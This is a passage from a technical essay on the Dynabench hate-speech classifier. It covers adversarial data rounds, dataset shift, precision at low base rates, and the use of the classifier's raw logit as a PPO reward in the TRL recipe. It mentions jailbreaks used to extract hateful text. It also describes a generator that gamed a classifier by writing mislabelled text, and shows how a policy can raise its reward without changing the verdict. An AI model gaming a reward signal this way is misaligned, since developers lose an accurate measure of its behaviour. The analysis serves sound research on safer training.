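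Shirali and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the gains to run out. In their model, each classifier is wrong on at most a small share ε of its training data. Annotators then find all of its mistakes, which are added to the next round's data. After three rounds, the three classifiers are combined by majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and this overlap is small because each classifier has trained on its predecessors' mistakes. If the starting data resemble the texts of interest, the vote's error is on the order of ε², or roughly 1 percent when ε is 10 percent, ignoring constants.

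Rounds after the third aren't guaranteed to reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which it never drops below ε²/8, however many rounds follow and however one weights the votes. These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the improvement that Wallace and colleagues saw. But in simulations on an image dataset and an inference dataset, the error also stopped falling well above zero. The guarantee for the first three rounds doesn't strictly apply to the Dynabench classifier, M4, because M4 is a single classifier and not a vote among several.

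Wrong labels make the problem worse. If annotators label a share of texts larger than ε more or less at random, no classifier can learn those labels, so the texts keep turning up as "mistakes" and come to make up a substantial part of the data. The falling agreement between the Dynabench checkers in rounds 3 and 4 may reflect this. The effect on M4 is probably small, because hardly any of its training data came from those rounds.

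### Four rounds of hate speech

Together, these results only weakly support the conclusion that the Dynabench project stopped too early. Ordinary data led for four rounds in the inference experiment, while Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds and trained M4 on only three of them. If that reasoning held, the same annotators would have done better to write ordinary texts.

The amount of data in a round varies between experiments. Four rounds of the inference experiment produced 2,200 sentences about ten passages, while four rounds on Dynabench produced 41,255 texts about hate speech in general. Nobody knows how large or broad a dataset would have to be before ordinary data stopped being the better choice, or whether ordinary data would ever have been better.

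The writers also differed, since Vidgen and colleagues used trained annotators and both controlled experiments used crowdworkers. The Dynabench data also include perturbations, which neither experiment used. The evidence on such edits is mixed. Kaushik and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which training on edited texts helped models on unfamiliar data, while Kiela and colleagues cite an experiment in which it didn't necessarily help.

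About a third of M4's training data is ordinary public text, and the question-answering results suggest that a mixture like this prevents much of the harm.

The closest experiment to the Dynabench project used German texts. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) also ran four rounds on the Dynabench platform, but changed the method each time. In the first round, annotators tried to fool the classifier however they liked. In the second, they checked machine translations of the English Dynabench texts that had fooled it, and in the third, they checked newspaper sentences that it had wrongly flagged as hate. In the fourth, they edited difficult texts to flip their labels.

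Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both the new test set and the German version of HateCheck, but lowered it slightly on ordinary web data. No comparison classifier was trained on extra ordinary data, so the gain may not be due to the attacks alone.

Goldzycher and colleagues did compare the rounds at equal size, by adding 800 texts from each to the original training data. The table shows the change in HateCheck accuracy, in percentage points:

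| 800 texts added from | Neutral statements about groups | Direct threats | All of HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free attacks | +46 | −8 | +2.8 |
| Translated attacks | −31 | +6 | +1.2 |
| Newspaper sentences | +45 | −27 | −2.1 |
| Edits that flip the label | +58 | −38 | +1.3 |
| All four, mixed | +55 | −7 | +9.8 |

Most of the single methods reduced one kind of error but increased another. Training on the newspaper sentences, almost all of them harmless, made the classifier flag fewer neutral statements but miss more threats. The translated attacks, 74 percent of which were hate, had the opposite effect. The mixture did far better than any single method, and its 800 texts produced most of the 12-point gain achieved with the full training set of 7,701.

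This raises some concern about M4 because most of its training data are copies of round 2 texts, although the list of tricks made that round quite varied.

### When a language model replaces the annotators

Developers of newer safety classifiers often have a language model write the attacks. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a generator that learns from the texts the classifier gets wrong. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed classifier retrained for six rounds on generated pairs of harmful and harmless text.

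The measured gains are modest. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that generated toxic text raised macro F1 from 77.8 to 79.0 for one recent classifier and from 78.6 to 80.2 for another. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned a generator on examples that were difficult for their classifier, then trained the classifier on 10,000 of the generator's texts. F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points on three test sets and fell by 11 points on the fourth, ToxicChat.

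The ToxicChat result is less bad than it looks, because a second measure, which covers all possible thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The classifier had become better at ranking texts, although its fixed threshold fit less well. The ranking matters more for a developer who uses the raw score as a reward.

Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator directly for the classifier's errors. It soon began to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and the reverse. The classifier's correct answers then counted as errors because the labels were wrong, so the generator was rewarded without finding any real weakness. The Dynabench rounds had human checkers to catch mislabelled texts.

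A classifier's resistance to attacks by people may also be weak evidence of its resistance to automated ones. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used an algorithm with access to a classifier's internals to replace individual words. It turned 33 to 69 percent of the texts into successful attacks, depending on the classifier and dataset. As a defence, training on extra adversarial data worked best on machine-written statements about minorities, but on Wikipedia comments, switching off a few of the classifier's internal components worked at least as well.

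### Reading a falling error rate

The error rate of the Dynabench target models halved over four rounds. That rate depends on both the model and the annotators trying to fool it, and both changed between rounds. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start to submit simple texts that aren't adversarial, which would lower the error rate even if the model hadn't improved. Annotators who get better with practice raise the error rate, which hides some of the model's progress.

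To separate these effects, researchers have to keep either the attackers or the model fixed. Wallace and colleagues included a fixed model, which workers fooled about equally often throughout the twenty rounds. They fooled the updated model less and less, so the decline was due to the model and not to tired workers. *FORK* (2026) tests every version of an attacker against every version of a guardrail. Most of the guardrail's improvement came in the early rounds, and each newer attacker still did slightly better against the current guardrail, though these figures come from the training examples.

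Dinan and colleagues tested each message on both their original model and the latest one. In the third round, 83 percent of messages got past the original model, up from 74 percent in the first round, but only 19 percent got past the retrained one, so the workers had not become worse at writing messages that evade detection. The Dynabench test sets also help separate changes in the model from changes in the workers, because every model was tested on the same texts. M4's higher scores on them show that it was better than M1 at handling this kind of attack, which the error rates alone could not show.

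Even a well-controlled decline in successful attacks applies only to the kind of attack people were making. Dinan and colleagues' workers averaged 4.56 successes out of 5 at first and 1.6 by the third round. When the researchers then let them reply within a conversation, where a harmless sentence can become cruel in context, the average rose to 2.89 against an even newer model. Likewise, annotators in Kirk and colleagues' first round easily fooled the target model with emoji, although it had an F1 of 0.85 on the earlier text-only test sets. A language model trained against the classifier's score is another new kind of attacker, and the error rates from the Dynabench rounds can't predict how often it will succeed.

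## How classifiers fare on text unlike their training data

A language model's output differs from anything the Dynabench annotators wrote, even before training rewards the model for exploiting the classifier's errors. This kind of difference between training data and later data is called dataset shift. Researchers have measured its effect on hate-speech classifiers using random Twitter posts, Reddit posts from different years and text written by language models. The Dynabench classifier did much worse on most of these than on HateCheck.

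### Three things that can change

Let x be a text and y its correct label. New data can differ from the training data in any of three properties: how often each kind of text appears, p(x); the share of texts that are hateful, p(y); and the chance that a text is hateful given its words, p(y|x).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes, so the classifier receives new kinds of text, but people would still label any given text the same way. The emoji attacks that Kirk and colleagues collected are an example, since replacing a group's name with an emoji leaves a hateful sentence hateful.

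In label shift, the proportions of hateful and harmless texts, p(y), change, but the texts in each class look the same as before. The Dynabench data are 54 percent hateful, for example, and a classifier trained on them may be used on a website where less than one percent of posts are hateful.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same words have a different correct label. Di Bonaventura and colleagues mention "gammon", which used to mean ham and became a political insult in Britain. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started from 21,263 entries in existing lists of abusive words and narrowed them to 19 with both a literal and a derogatory sense, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". People still use these words literally, so a classifier can't rely on the word alone to identify abuse.

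Concept shift can also happen without any change in the language, if a classifier's new users define hate differently. "Men are vermin" is not hate under the Dynabench guidelines, but it would count as hate in many other datasets.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. More labelled examples of the new kind of text can fix covariate shift, but they make concept shift worse if their labels follow the old definition. Label shift can be corrected arithmetically, without new examples, but the correction is of little use to a developer who uses the classifier as a reward signal.

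### What happens when hate is rare

M4, the Dynabench classifier, caught 95 percent of HateCheck's hateful texts and wrongly flagged 7 percent of its harmless ones when Vidgen and colleagues tested it. If π is the share of hate in some new collection of texts and these rates stay the same, precision is:

precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.07(1 − π))

The table applies the formula to 100,000 texts:

| Share of hate | Hateful texts | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
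|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54,000 | 51,300 | 3,220 | 94% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 6,930 | 12% |
| 0.4% | 400 | 380 | 6,972 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 6,993 | 1.3% |

In every row, the classifier catches 95 percent of hateful texts and wrongly flags seven percent of harmless ones. But when hateful texts are rare, almost everything it flags is harmless. If one percent of texts are hateful, it would have to flag fewer than one percent of the harmless ones to reach a precision of even 50 percent.

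These figures are also a best case, because HateCheck's sentences are short and simple. Real posts will probably produce more errors of both kinds.

Bayes' rule, which corrected the Perspective score in the earlier example, also gives the standard correction for label shift. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training data, and only the share of hate has changed from π to π′, the new odds that a text is hateful are:

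new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

About 41 percent of M4's training texts are labeled as hate or toxicity, counting the repeated copies of round 2. If the share of hate drops to 1 percent, the correction divides the odds by about 69, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.12. This is equivalent to subtracting about 4.2 from the gap between the "hate" and "not hate" logits.

The correction would help a moderator estimate realistically how many flagged posts are really hateful. But it subtracts the same 4.2 from every text's score, so it can't change their order. If a harmless sentence scored worse than a hateful one before the correction, a language model trained on the corrected scores would still learn to prefer the hateful one.

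### A random day on Twitter

Academic datasets contain far more hate than ordinary text because researchers usually use keywords to search for it. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by sampling randomly from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. The team drew 20,000 tweets, excluding retweets, for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

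Hate made up 0.7 percent of the tweets on average. The share was 0.4 percent in English, 1.7 percent in India and 0.2 percent in Kenya. The archive captured each tweet ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had probably removed few, if any, hateful tweets by then.

To compare classifiers, the team used average precision. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers every possible threshold. A classifier that ranks all hateful texts above all harmless ones gets 100 percent, while one that ranks at random gets roughly the share of hate in the data. The table shows the results for English, including the Dynabench classifier under its full name:

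| Classifier | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random English tweets | Random US tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench (r4-target) | 98.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Perspective | 95.1 | 52.9 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| BERTweet hate speech | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| DehateBERT | 75.0 | 48.7 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| BERT HateXplain | 74.3 | 47.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| IMSyPP | 65.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Dynabench classifier scores highest on HateCheck and on the academic datasets, but ranks fourth of six on the English tweets and fifth on the US ones. Its score on the academic datasets may be inflated, because Tonneau and colleagues combined all existing English hate-speech datasets for that test, very likely including some of the public data the classifier was trained on.

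The low share of hate among the tweets could account for much of the drop in average precision from 98.7 to 4.2, so the drop does not measure how much worse the classifier got. Most of HateCheck is hateful, so even a random ranking would score about 69 there, against 0.4 on the tweets. Consider a classifier that kept M4's error rates from HateCheck but ranked the texts it flagged no better than chance. If 0.4 percent of texts were hateful, its average precision would be about 5, close to what Tonneau and colleagues measured.

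It can't explain why Perspective and BERTweet did better, though, since all six classifiers scored the same tweets. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that Perspective, unlike academic classifiers, was optimised for real-world text. The sample contains only about 80 hateful English tweets, so the margins of error are wide (plus or minus 2.2 points for the Dynabench classifier and 3.5 for Perspective), and the order could easily change with another day's tweets. But the Dynabench classifier's lead on HateCheck doesn't seem to carry over.

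#### What the classifiers got wrong

Many of the false positives were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. In English and in the US sample, the best classifier gave its very highest scores to offensive tweets more often than to hateful ones.

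Neutral tweets also got high scores. Some mentioned hate without endorsing it, such as a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the original tweet.

Some of the misses come from differing definitions of hate. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, including a German tweet that called the Greens vermin. Such attacks were common in English and made up 66 percent of hate in German. Vidgen and colleagues' definition doesn't mention politics, so a classifier that followed the Dynabench guidelines perfectly would still miss some of the hate in this test.

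#### Differences between countries

The best classifier for each place reached an average precision of 42.9 in India and 30.9 in Nigeria, but only 12.3 in the United States and 9.1 in Kenya. English and American data are by far the most plentiful, so the amount of training data doesn't seem to limit performance. Across the 12 samples, scores had no significant relation to the amount of labelled data, but they were higher where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76).

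Part of India's lead is probably due to its higher share of hate, which by itself raises average precision. A high share of hate can't explain the result for Nigeria, where only 0.3 percent of tweets were hateful. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored highest there, while Perspective scored just 8.6. The Nigerian classifier had an advantage, though, because the guidelines for labelling the new tweets drew on the same definition as its training data.

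Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public classifiers make too many errors to moderate without human review. To catch more than 80 percent of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10 percent of all tweets, or about 5.1 million English tweets a day. No one reviews the scores this way when a classifier supplies the reward for a language model.

### Older posts and newer words

A released classifier doesn't adapt as language changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how much this affects 20 models, including all four released Dynabench checkpoints. Their first experiment used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. They computed macro F1 for each year and averaged the results, so every year counted equally.

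In the second experiment, they took 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair mean the same, but one of them contains a word or sense that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". They also tested the models on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, for the Dynabench checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | HateCheck | HateXplain | Implicit Hate Corpus | Reddit, 2017 to 2022 | New words |
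|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1-target | 62.4 | 69.9 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| r2-target | 83.0 | 69.9 | 63.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| r3-target | 92.1 | 71.0 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| r4-target | 94.9 | 70.8 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

The adversarial rounds raised the HateCheck score by more than 30 points. They added about one point on HateXplain, a set of real posts from Twitter and Gab, and nothing on the Reddit posts. For comparison, Perspective scored 63.5 on the Reddit posts, and GPT-4o, the best of the 20, scored 70.8.

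Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't make models more robust to changes over time, noting that r2, r3 and r4 all score below r1. r2 and r3 are clearly behind, but r4 trails by only about half a point. It also beats r1 at recognising hate in three of the six years (2017, 2018 and 2022). Its F1 for hateful posts averages 39.9 over all six years, against 38.8 for r1, although this lead depends entirely on 2017. On harmless posts, r1 is ahead every year. Overall, r4 did about as well as r1 after three more rounds of adversarial training.

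#### How much of this is due to time

The paper reports that most models got worse at detecting hate between 2017 and 2022 and better at recognising harmless posts. It attributes the decline in detection to outdated associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham. A drop in the share of hate in the sample is another likely cause.

The share of hateful posts in each year can be estimated from the paper's results for one small model, FLAN-T5-small, which labelled nearly every post harmless. If a fraction q of posts is harmless, a model that labels every post harmless gets an F1 of 2q / (1 + q) on the "not hate" label. FLAN-T5-small's scores of 67.1 for 2017 and 82.8 for 2022 imply that about 50 percent of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 29 percent in 2022. When fewer posts are hateful, the F1 for hate tends to fall and the F1 for harmless text tends to rise, even if a classifier's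 error rates don't change.

The Dynabench classifier also showed no sign of doing best on posts from the time of its training data. Annotators worked on that data from September 2020 to January 2021, but the classifier's F1 for hate was 50.6 on posts from 2017, 37.2 on those from 2020 and 36.5 on those from 2022. The posts also differ from the training data in place and platform, and these differences may matter more than time.

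New words had a small effect on the Dynabench checkpoints. A classifier should give both sentences in a pair the same label because they mean the same thing, but r4 changed its answer for 6.5 percent of the pairs (about 22) and r1 for 3.5 percent (about 12). GPT-4o changed its answer for 9.4 percent.

#### Do ordinary benchmarks predict these results?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four ordinary benchmarks and compared those rankings with the ones from the two new experiments. Seven of the eight rank correlations were negative. The correlation between the rankings on HateCheck and on the Reddit posts, for example, was −0.27, with a 90 percent interval from −0.59 to 0.13.

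All eight intervals include zero, so the evidence is too weak to show that models with better benchmark scores do worse on the new tests. But the intervals for the Reddit posts rule out a strong positive relation, since none extends above 0.24. HateCheck scores are therefore of little use to a developer choosing a classifier for posts like these.

#### Clearer evidence of drift

Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15 percent of their macro F1 on text far from the period of their training data. One of the longest studies of such drift uses Persian. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, collected 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022 and had three native speakers label them. They then tested a classifier that had trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023:

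| Training data | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to early 2023 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 65.2 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| All years, 2013 to 2022 | 64.0 | 66.9 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |

Drift seems to explain only part of the first row's drop of more than 20 points over five to seven years. The classifier in the second row, which was trained on tweets from every year, scored 6 to 12 points higher on the early tweets than the one in the first row, but it still scored much lower on them than on recent tweets. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets used a more varied vocabulary. Hate was also rarer in the early samples.

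The test goes from recent training data to older tweets, whereas a released classifier must handle newer text. It is reasonable to expect losses in that direction as well, but their size could differ.

### Text written by language models

Developers who use a classifier as a reward need to know how well it works on machine-written text. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write about 34 identity groups, using three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones. They gave each model the plain prompts and also two "jailbreaks", instructions that get around a model's refusal to write hateful text. After removing refusals, they labelled the remaining 7,838 texts by hand and ran them through eight classifiers.

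One of these, listed as LFTW, is a RoBERTa model that learned from the Dynabench data. It is probably the Dynabench classifier itself, the only one of the four checkpoints among the five most downloaded English classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested. The table shows its macro F1 for each source of text, multiplied by 100. It also shows the share of hate and how well the human annotators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

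| Source of the text | Share of hate | Annotator agreement | LFTW | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.91 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.93 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.95 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.71 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.96 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.61 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| People | not given | not given | 66.0 | 67.9 |

LFTW scored 82.5 overall on the machine-written texts and 66.0 on a set of human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Shen and colleagues see this as support for using such classifiers to make language models safer. They think the scores differ because human writing is more varied, and the machine-written texts overlap with part of it.

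The way they collected the texts probably helped as well. Six simple prompts will produce many similar answers, and jailbreaks tend to produce blatant hate, which is easier to recognise. The collection also has a far higher share of hate than the text a classifier would process in ordinary use.

The scores for GPT-4 show that a change in style alone can cause errors. GPT-4 used profanity in 53 percent of its harmless texts, often just for emphasis, compared with 17 percent for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly labeled 82 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts, but only 46 percent of GPT-4's. The human annotators, by contrast, agreed with one another more on GPT-4's texts than on any other model's. Another classifier, TweetHate, still scored 82.4 on GPT-4's texts.

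Meta's OPT is probably the closest model in the table to one that developers would train with a reward. The other five had already learned to follow instructions, while OPT only continues the text it gets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT's outputs in this dataset as containing fragments, forum-style replies and incomplete text. LFTW scored lower on OPT's text than on any other model's, and less than three points above its score on human posts.

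Some of those errors may come from the texts themselves, since a sentence that breaks off or makes no sense may have no correct label. People also disagreed most about OPT's texts. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found the same in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini as the annotator. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from those of human annotators on 36 percent of a sample of new OPT texts, compared with 12 percent across all models.

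#### The share of hate depends on the model

Becker and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which had produced about 300 hateful texts in the original study, produced none in the new one. The newer GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS also produced none, while Mistral-Instruct wrote 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. Excluding refusals, about 17 percent of all the texts were hateful with plain prompts and 66 percent with jailbreaks.

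A classifier's precision on machine-written text depends heavily on which model wrote the text and what prompts it was given. If the model writes no hate speech, every text the classifier flags is harmless, so its precision is zero however good it is.

#### Results vary between human datasets too

Zhang and colleagues tested the Dynabench-trained RoBERTa on four datasets. Its F1 was 82.3 on the Davidson tweets, 79.4 on the HateBench texts, 72.4 on HateXplain and 66.7 on the human-written posts that Shen and colleagues used. The Davidson score is the least informative, because the classifier had probably trained on many of those tweets. Vidgen and colleagues list them among the public data in round 0.

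Other classifiers varied even more, so the Dynabench classifier isn't unusually fragile. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 85.3 on the HateBench texts and 55.5 on the human posts. The accuracy of each of these classifiers depends on the text, so a developer has to test one on the kind of text it will score.

### Why a policy's output combines all three shifts

During reinforcement learning, the classifier scores text written by the language model being trained. This text differs from the Dynabench data simultaneously in the distribution of texts (p(x)), the distribution of labels (p(y)) and the probability of each label for a given text (p(y|x)).

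A policy's outputs differ in form from the classifier's training data. Dynabench annotators wrote complete statements that could pass as posts, while a policy continues someone else's sentence, and developers usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens. The cutoff can remove the part that decides the label. If the policy quotes a hateful statement and reaches the limit before condemning it, the classifier receives only the hateful part.

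Hate is also much rarer in a policy's output than in the Dynabench data. If the policy continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, most of the prompts aren't very toxic, and most toxic text isn't hateful. The policy will still probably write more hate than people do on an average day on Twitter, because many of the prompts come from toxic sentences. If one continuation in a hundred is hateful and the HateCheck error rates hold, the classifier flags about seven harmless continuations for every hateful one, so most of the pressure to avoid flagged text falls on harmless sentences.

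The correct label for the same words can also change. The Dynabench annotators judged texts as if somebody had posted them, and a post has an author and usually an audience, while a language model's continuation has neither. "They should all go back where they came from" could be the narrator's opinion in one story and the villain's line in another, and the words that show which it is may be in the prompt. A classifier that scores only the continuation has to give both the same score. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators had the same problem with replies separated from their conversations.

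The classifier's labels may also differ from what the developer wants. A developer who wants a generally polite model would count "You make me sick" as a failure, but a perfectly accurate hate-speech classifier would reward it because it isn't hate speech.

These mismatches exist before training starts, and training the policy adds to them. As the policy learns to avoid hate speech, hate speech becomes even rarer in its outputs, and a growing share of the texts the classifier flags are harmless.

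## Turning a classifier's output into a reward

A few lines of code are enough to reward a language model with the Dynabench classifier. Hugging Face publishes them in the documentation for TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), its library for training language models by reward, and students and researchers have copied them since at least 2023. Most of the published example deals with practical matters such as prompt length and memory. One line sets which of the classifier's numbers becomes the reward, and that choice affects what the language model can learn.

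### The TRL recipe

The recipe has five steps:

1. Take the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective scored above 0.3 for toxicity.
2. Cut each one to between 10 and 15 tokens.
3. Have the policy write a continuation of 30 tokens.
4. Run the Dynabench classifier and use its raw "not hate" logit as the reward.
5. Update the policy with PPO and repeat with new prompts.

Hugging Face filters the prompts so that the policy writes toxic text more often and has more to learn from. Such text is rare without a filter. When four small models continued a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, the classifier assigned each model's text an average hate probability of only 0.008 to 0.020. The developers chose GPT-Neo 125M, which had the highest average, as their smallest policy.

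They also tried prompts of 5 to 8 tokens and of 15 to 20. Prompt length did not affect whether training converged, but longer prompts led the model to write more toxic text, so they chose a compromise length. To train their largest policy, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, they stored its weights at half precision and let the policy and the reference model share some frozen layers. Large policies could still collapse if the learning rate was too high.

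*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) had already described PPO training with a toxicity classifier that the researchers built for the purpose and trained further to reduce its bias around social identities. The TRL recipe uses an off-the-shelf classifier and has no debiasing step, although Hugging Face warns readers about bias in toxicity classifiers.

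#### How the recipe spread

Many people probably came across this method in *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course from DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services with 436,084 enrolments. The third lab, which not all of those students will have reached, uses the same classifier and logit to train a model called FLAN-T5 to write less toxic summaries of conversations.

*Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) is a published copy of the lab with its outputs. The training run uses only ten batches of 16 conversations and changes only 1.4 percent of the model's parameters. The average hate probability rose from 0.030 to 0.043. Another student reported a similar rise in a forum post titled *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*. Both tests used only 11 conversations, and there was hardly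 any hate to remove, so these results are poor evidence against the method.

The lab's code also had a bug, which a student described in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*. The software lists the two labels from highest to lowest score, but the code always uses the first score as the "not hate" score. When the classifier rates a text as hateful, the policy therefore gets the hate logit as its reward. In the student's example, the logits were 2.82 for "hate" and −3.16 for "not hate". The text should have earned −3.16, but the lab's code would have given it 2.82, almost as much as the 3.11 that a harmless sentence earned.

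Course staff acknowledged the report. Another student pointed out that the bug did little damage in the lab, where nearly every text is harmless, but anyone who reused the code on more toxic data would have trained a model towards hate. While looking into the bug, the staff noticed that the code also scores each conversation together with its summary, so a rude conversation lowers the reward for a polite summary. Hugging Face's own code uses the "not hate" logit directly and doesn't have the label bug.

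Researchers have used the method too. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) reports experiments with two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, and a RoBERTa reward model trained on the Dynabench data. TRL now keeps its PPO trainer among its experimental features (Hugging Face, *PPO Trainer*), but the recipe is still in use. In October 2026, Liu, Tang and colleagues used it in *RL-IF* to test a method for identifying which of a policy's own outputs help or harm its training. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B for 300 rounds of 64 continuations, with the same toxicity threshold, prompt lengths and classifier, and used the raw logit because the reference implementation does.

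### Probability, logarithm or raw logit

Hugging Face tried three rewards: the probability of "not hate", a logarithm, and the raw "not hate" logit. Training converged most smoothly with the raw logit. The developers don't give figures for this comparison or explain the result.

It isn't clear which logarithm they tried. They call it "the log of the toxicity score", but taken literally, that would reward toxic text. They may have meant log P(not hate) or −log P(hate), and the two behave very differently. With *g* for the gap *n* − *h* between the "not hate" and "hate" logits, the formulas are:

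P(not hate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

log P(not hate) = −log(1 + e^(−g))

−log P(hate) = log(1 + e^g)

The table shows what each reward would be for five imaginary texts:

| Logits (not hate, hate) | P(not hate) | log P(not hate) | −log P(hate) | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−6, 6) | 0.000006 | −12.0 | 0.000006 | −6 |
| (−3, 3) | 0.0025 | −6.0 | 0.0025 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
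| (3, −3) | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 6.0 | 3 |
| (6, −6) | 0.999994 | −0.000006 | 12.0 | 6 |

The classifier already labels the text in the fourth row harmless with high confidence. If the policy moves from writing texts like that one to texts like the one in the last row, the probability and log P(not hate) both rise by just 0.0025, while the raw logit doubles from 3 to 6 and −log P(hate) doubles from 6 to 12. So with the raw logit, the policy still has a strong incentive to change its writing after the classifier confidently labels it harmless.

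For the most hateful texts, log P(not hate) is the most sensitive of the four. It rises by 6 from the first row to the second, while the probability hardly changes. This reward therefore penalizes the worst texts heavily and harmless ones very little, which is arguably what a developer wants.

The raw logit may have worked more smoothly because the classifier rates most continuations as harmless from the start. A reward based on probability therefore gives nearly all of them the same score, which leaves PPO few differences to learn from, while the raw logit spreads the scores out. But most of the added differences are between texts that the classifier already rates as harmless, so a smoothly rising reward isn't evidence that the text is getting better. Logits also cover a wider range than probabilities, which gives the reward more weight against the same KL penalty.

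*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a related problem. As training goes on, a policy writes fewer low-reward texts, which limits how quickly it can learn to avoid the rest. In a small experiment that used the non-toxic logit of a different classifier as the reward, several training methods reached almost the same average reward. Some still produced more low-reward texts than others, which a developer who watches only the average would miss.

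Other researchers use bounded rewards. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses 1 minus the Perspective score. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which is about rewriting toxic sentences, combines a classifier's probability that the new sentence is non-toxic with a measure of how well it keeps the original meaning.

Even with a bounded reward, training can push a policy towards tiny improvements, because some algorithms rescale the reward. *Text Detoxification* uses GRPO, which samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four outputs have probabilities of 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996, and nothing else counts towards the reward. Their rescaled rewards are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as for probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the paper's set-up, differences in meaning would usually outweigh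 such small differences in probability.

### Higher reward, same verdict

The raw logit has a further weakness, which follows from how developers train classifiers. The usual training objective is cross-entropy loss. For a text labelled "not hate", it is:

loss = −log P(not hate) = log(1 + e^(h − n))

The loss, like the probability, depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of (3, −3) and (5, −1) both give a "not hate" probability of 0.9975, so the classifier's training favors neither pair. But when the "not hate" logit is used as the reward, the two pairs give rewards of 3 and 5. A policy that moved from the first pair to the second would gain two points with no change in the classifier's predicted probability.

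The reward can even rise when the classifier's probability of hate rises. Logits of (4, 5) give a 73 percent probability of hate but a higher reward than logits of (3, −3).

This is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental finding, and the TRL documentation doesn't discuss it. Its practical importance depends on how much the two logits really move up and down together. To measure that, the reward can be split into two parts:

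n = (n − h)/2 + (n + h)/2

The first term is half the gap, which determines the verdict. The second is the average of the two logits, which has no effect on the verdict. The table applies this to five real outputs of the Dynabench classifier. Fernando published the two about a film, and the other three come from a student's forum post, *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*:

| Text | Reward (*n*) | Half the gap | Average logit | P(not hate) |
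|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone "didn't like the movie" | 3.11 | 2.80 | 0.31 | 0.996 |
| The movie was "terrible, dumb and stupid" | −0.69 | −0.53 | −0.16 | 0.256 |
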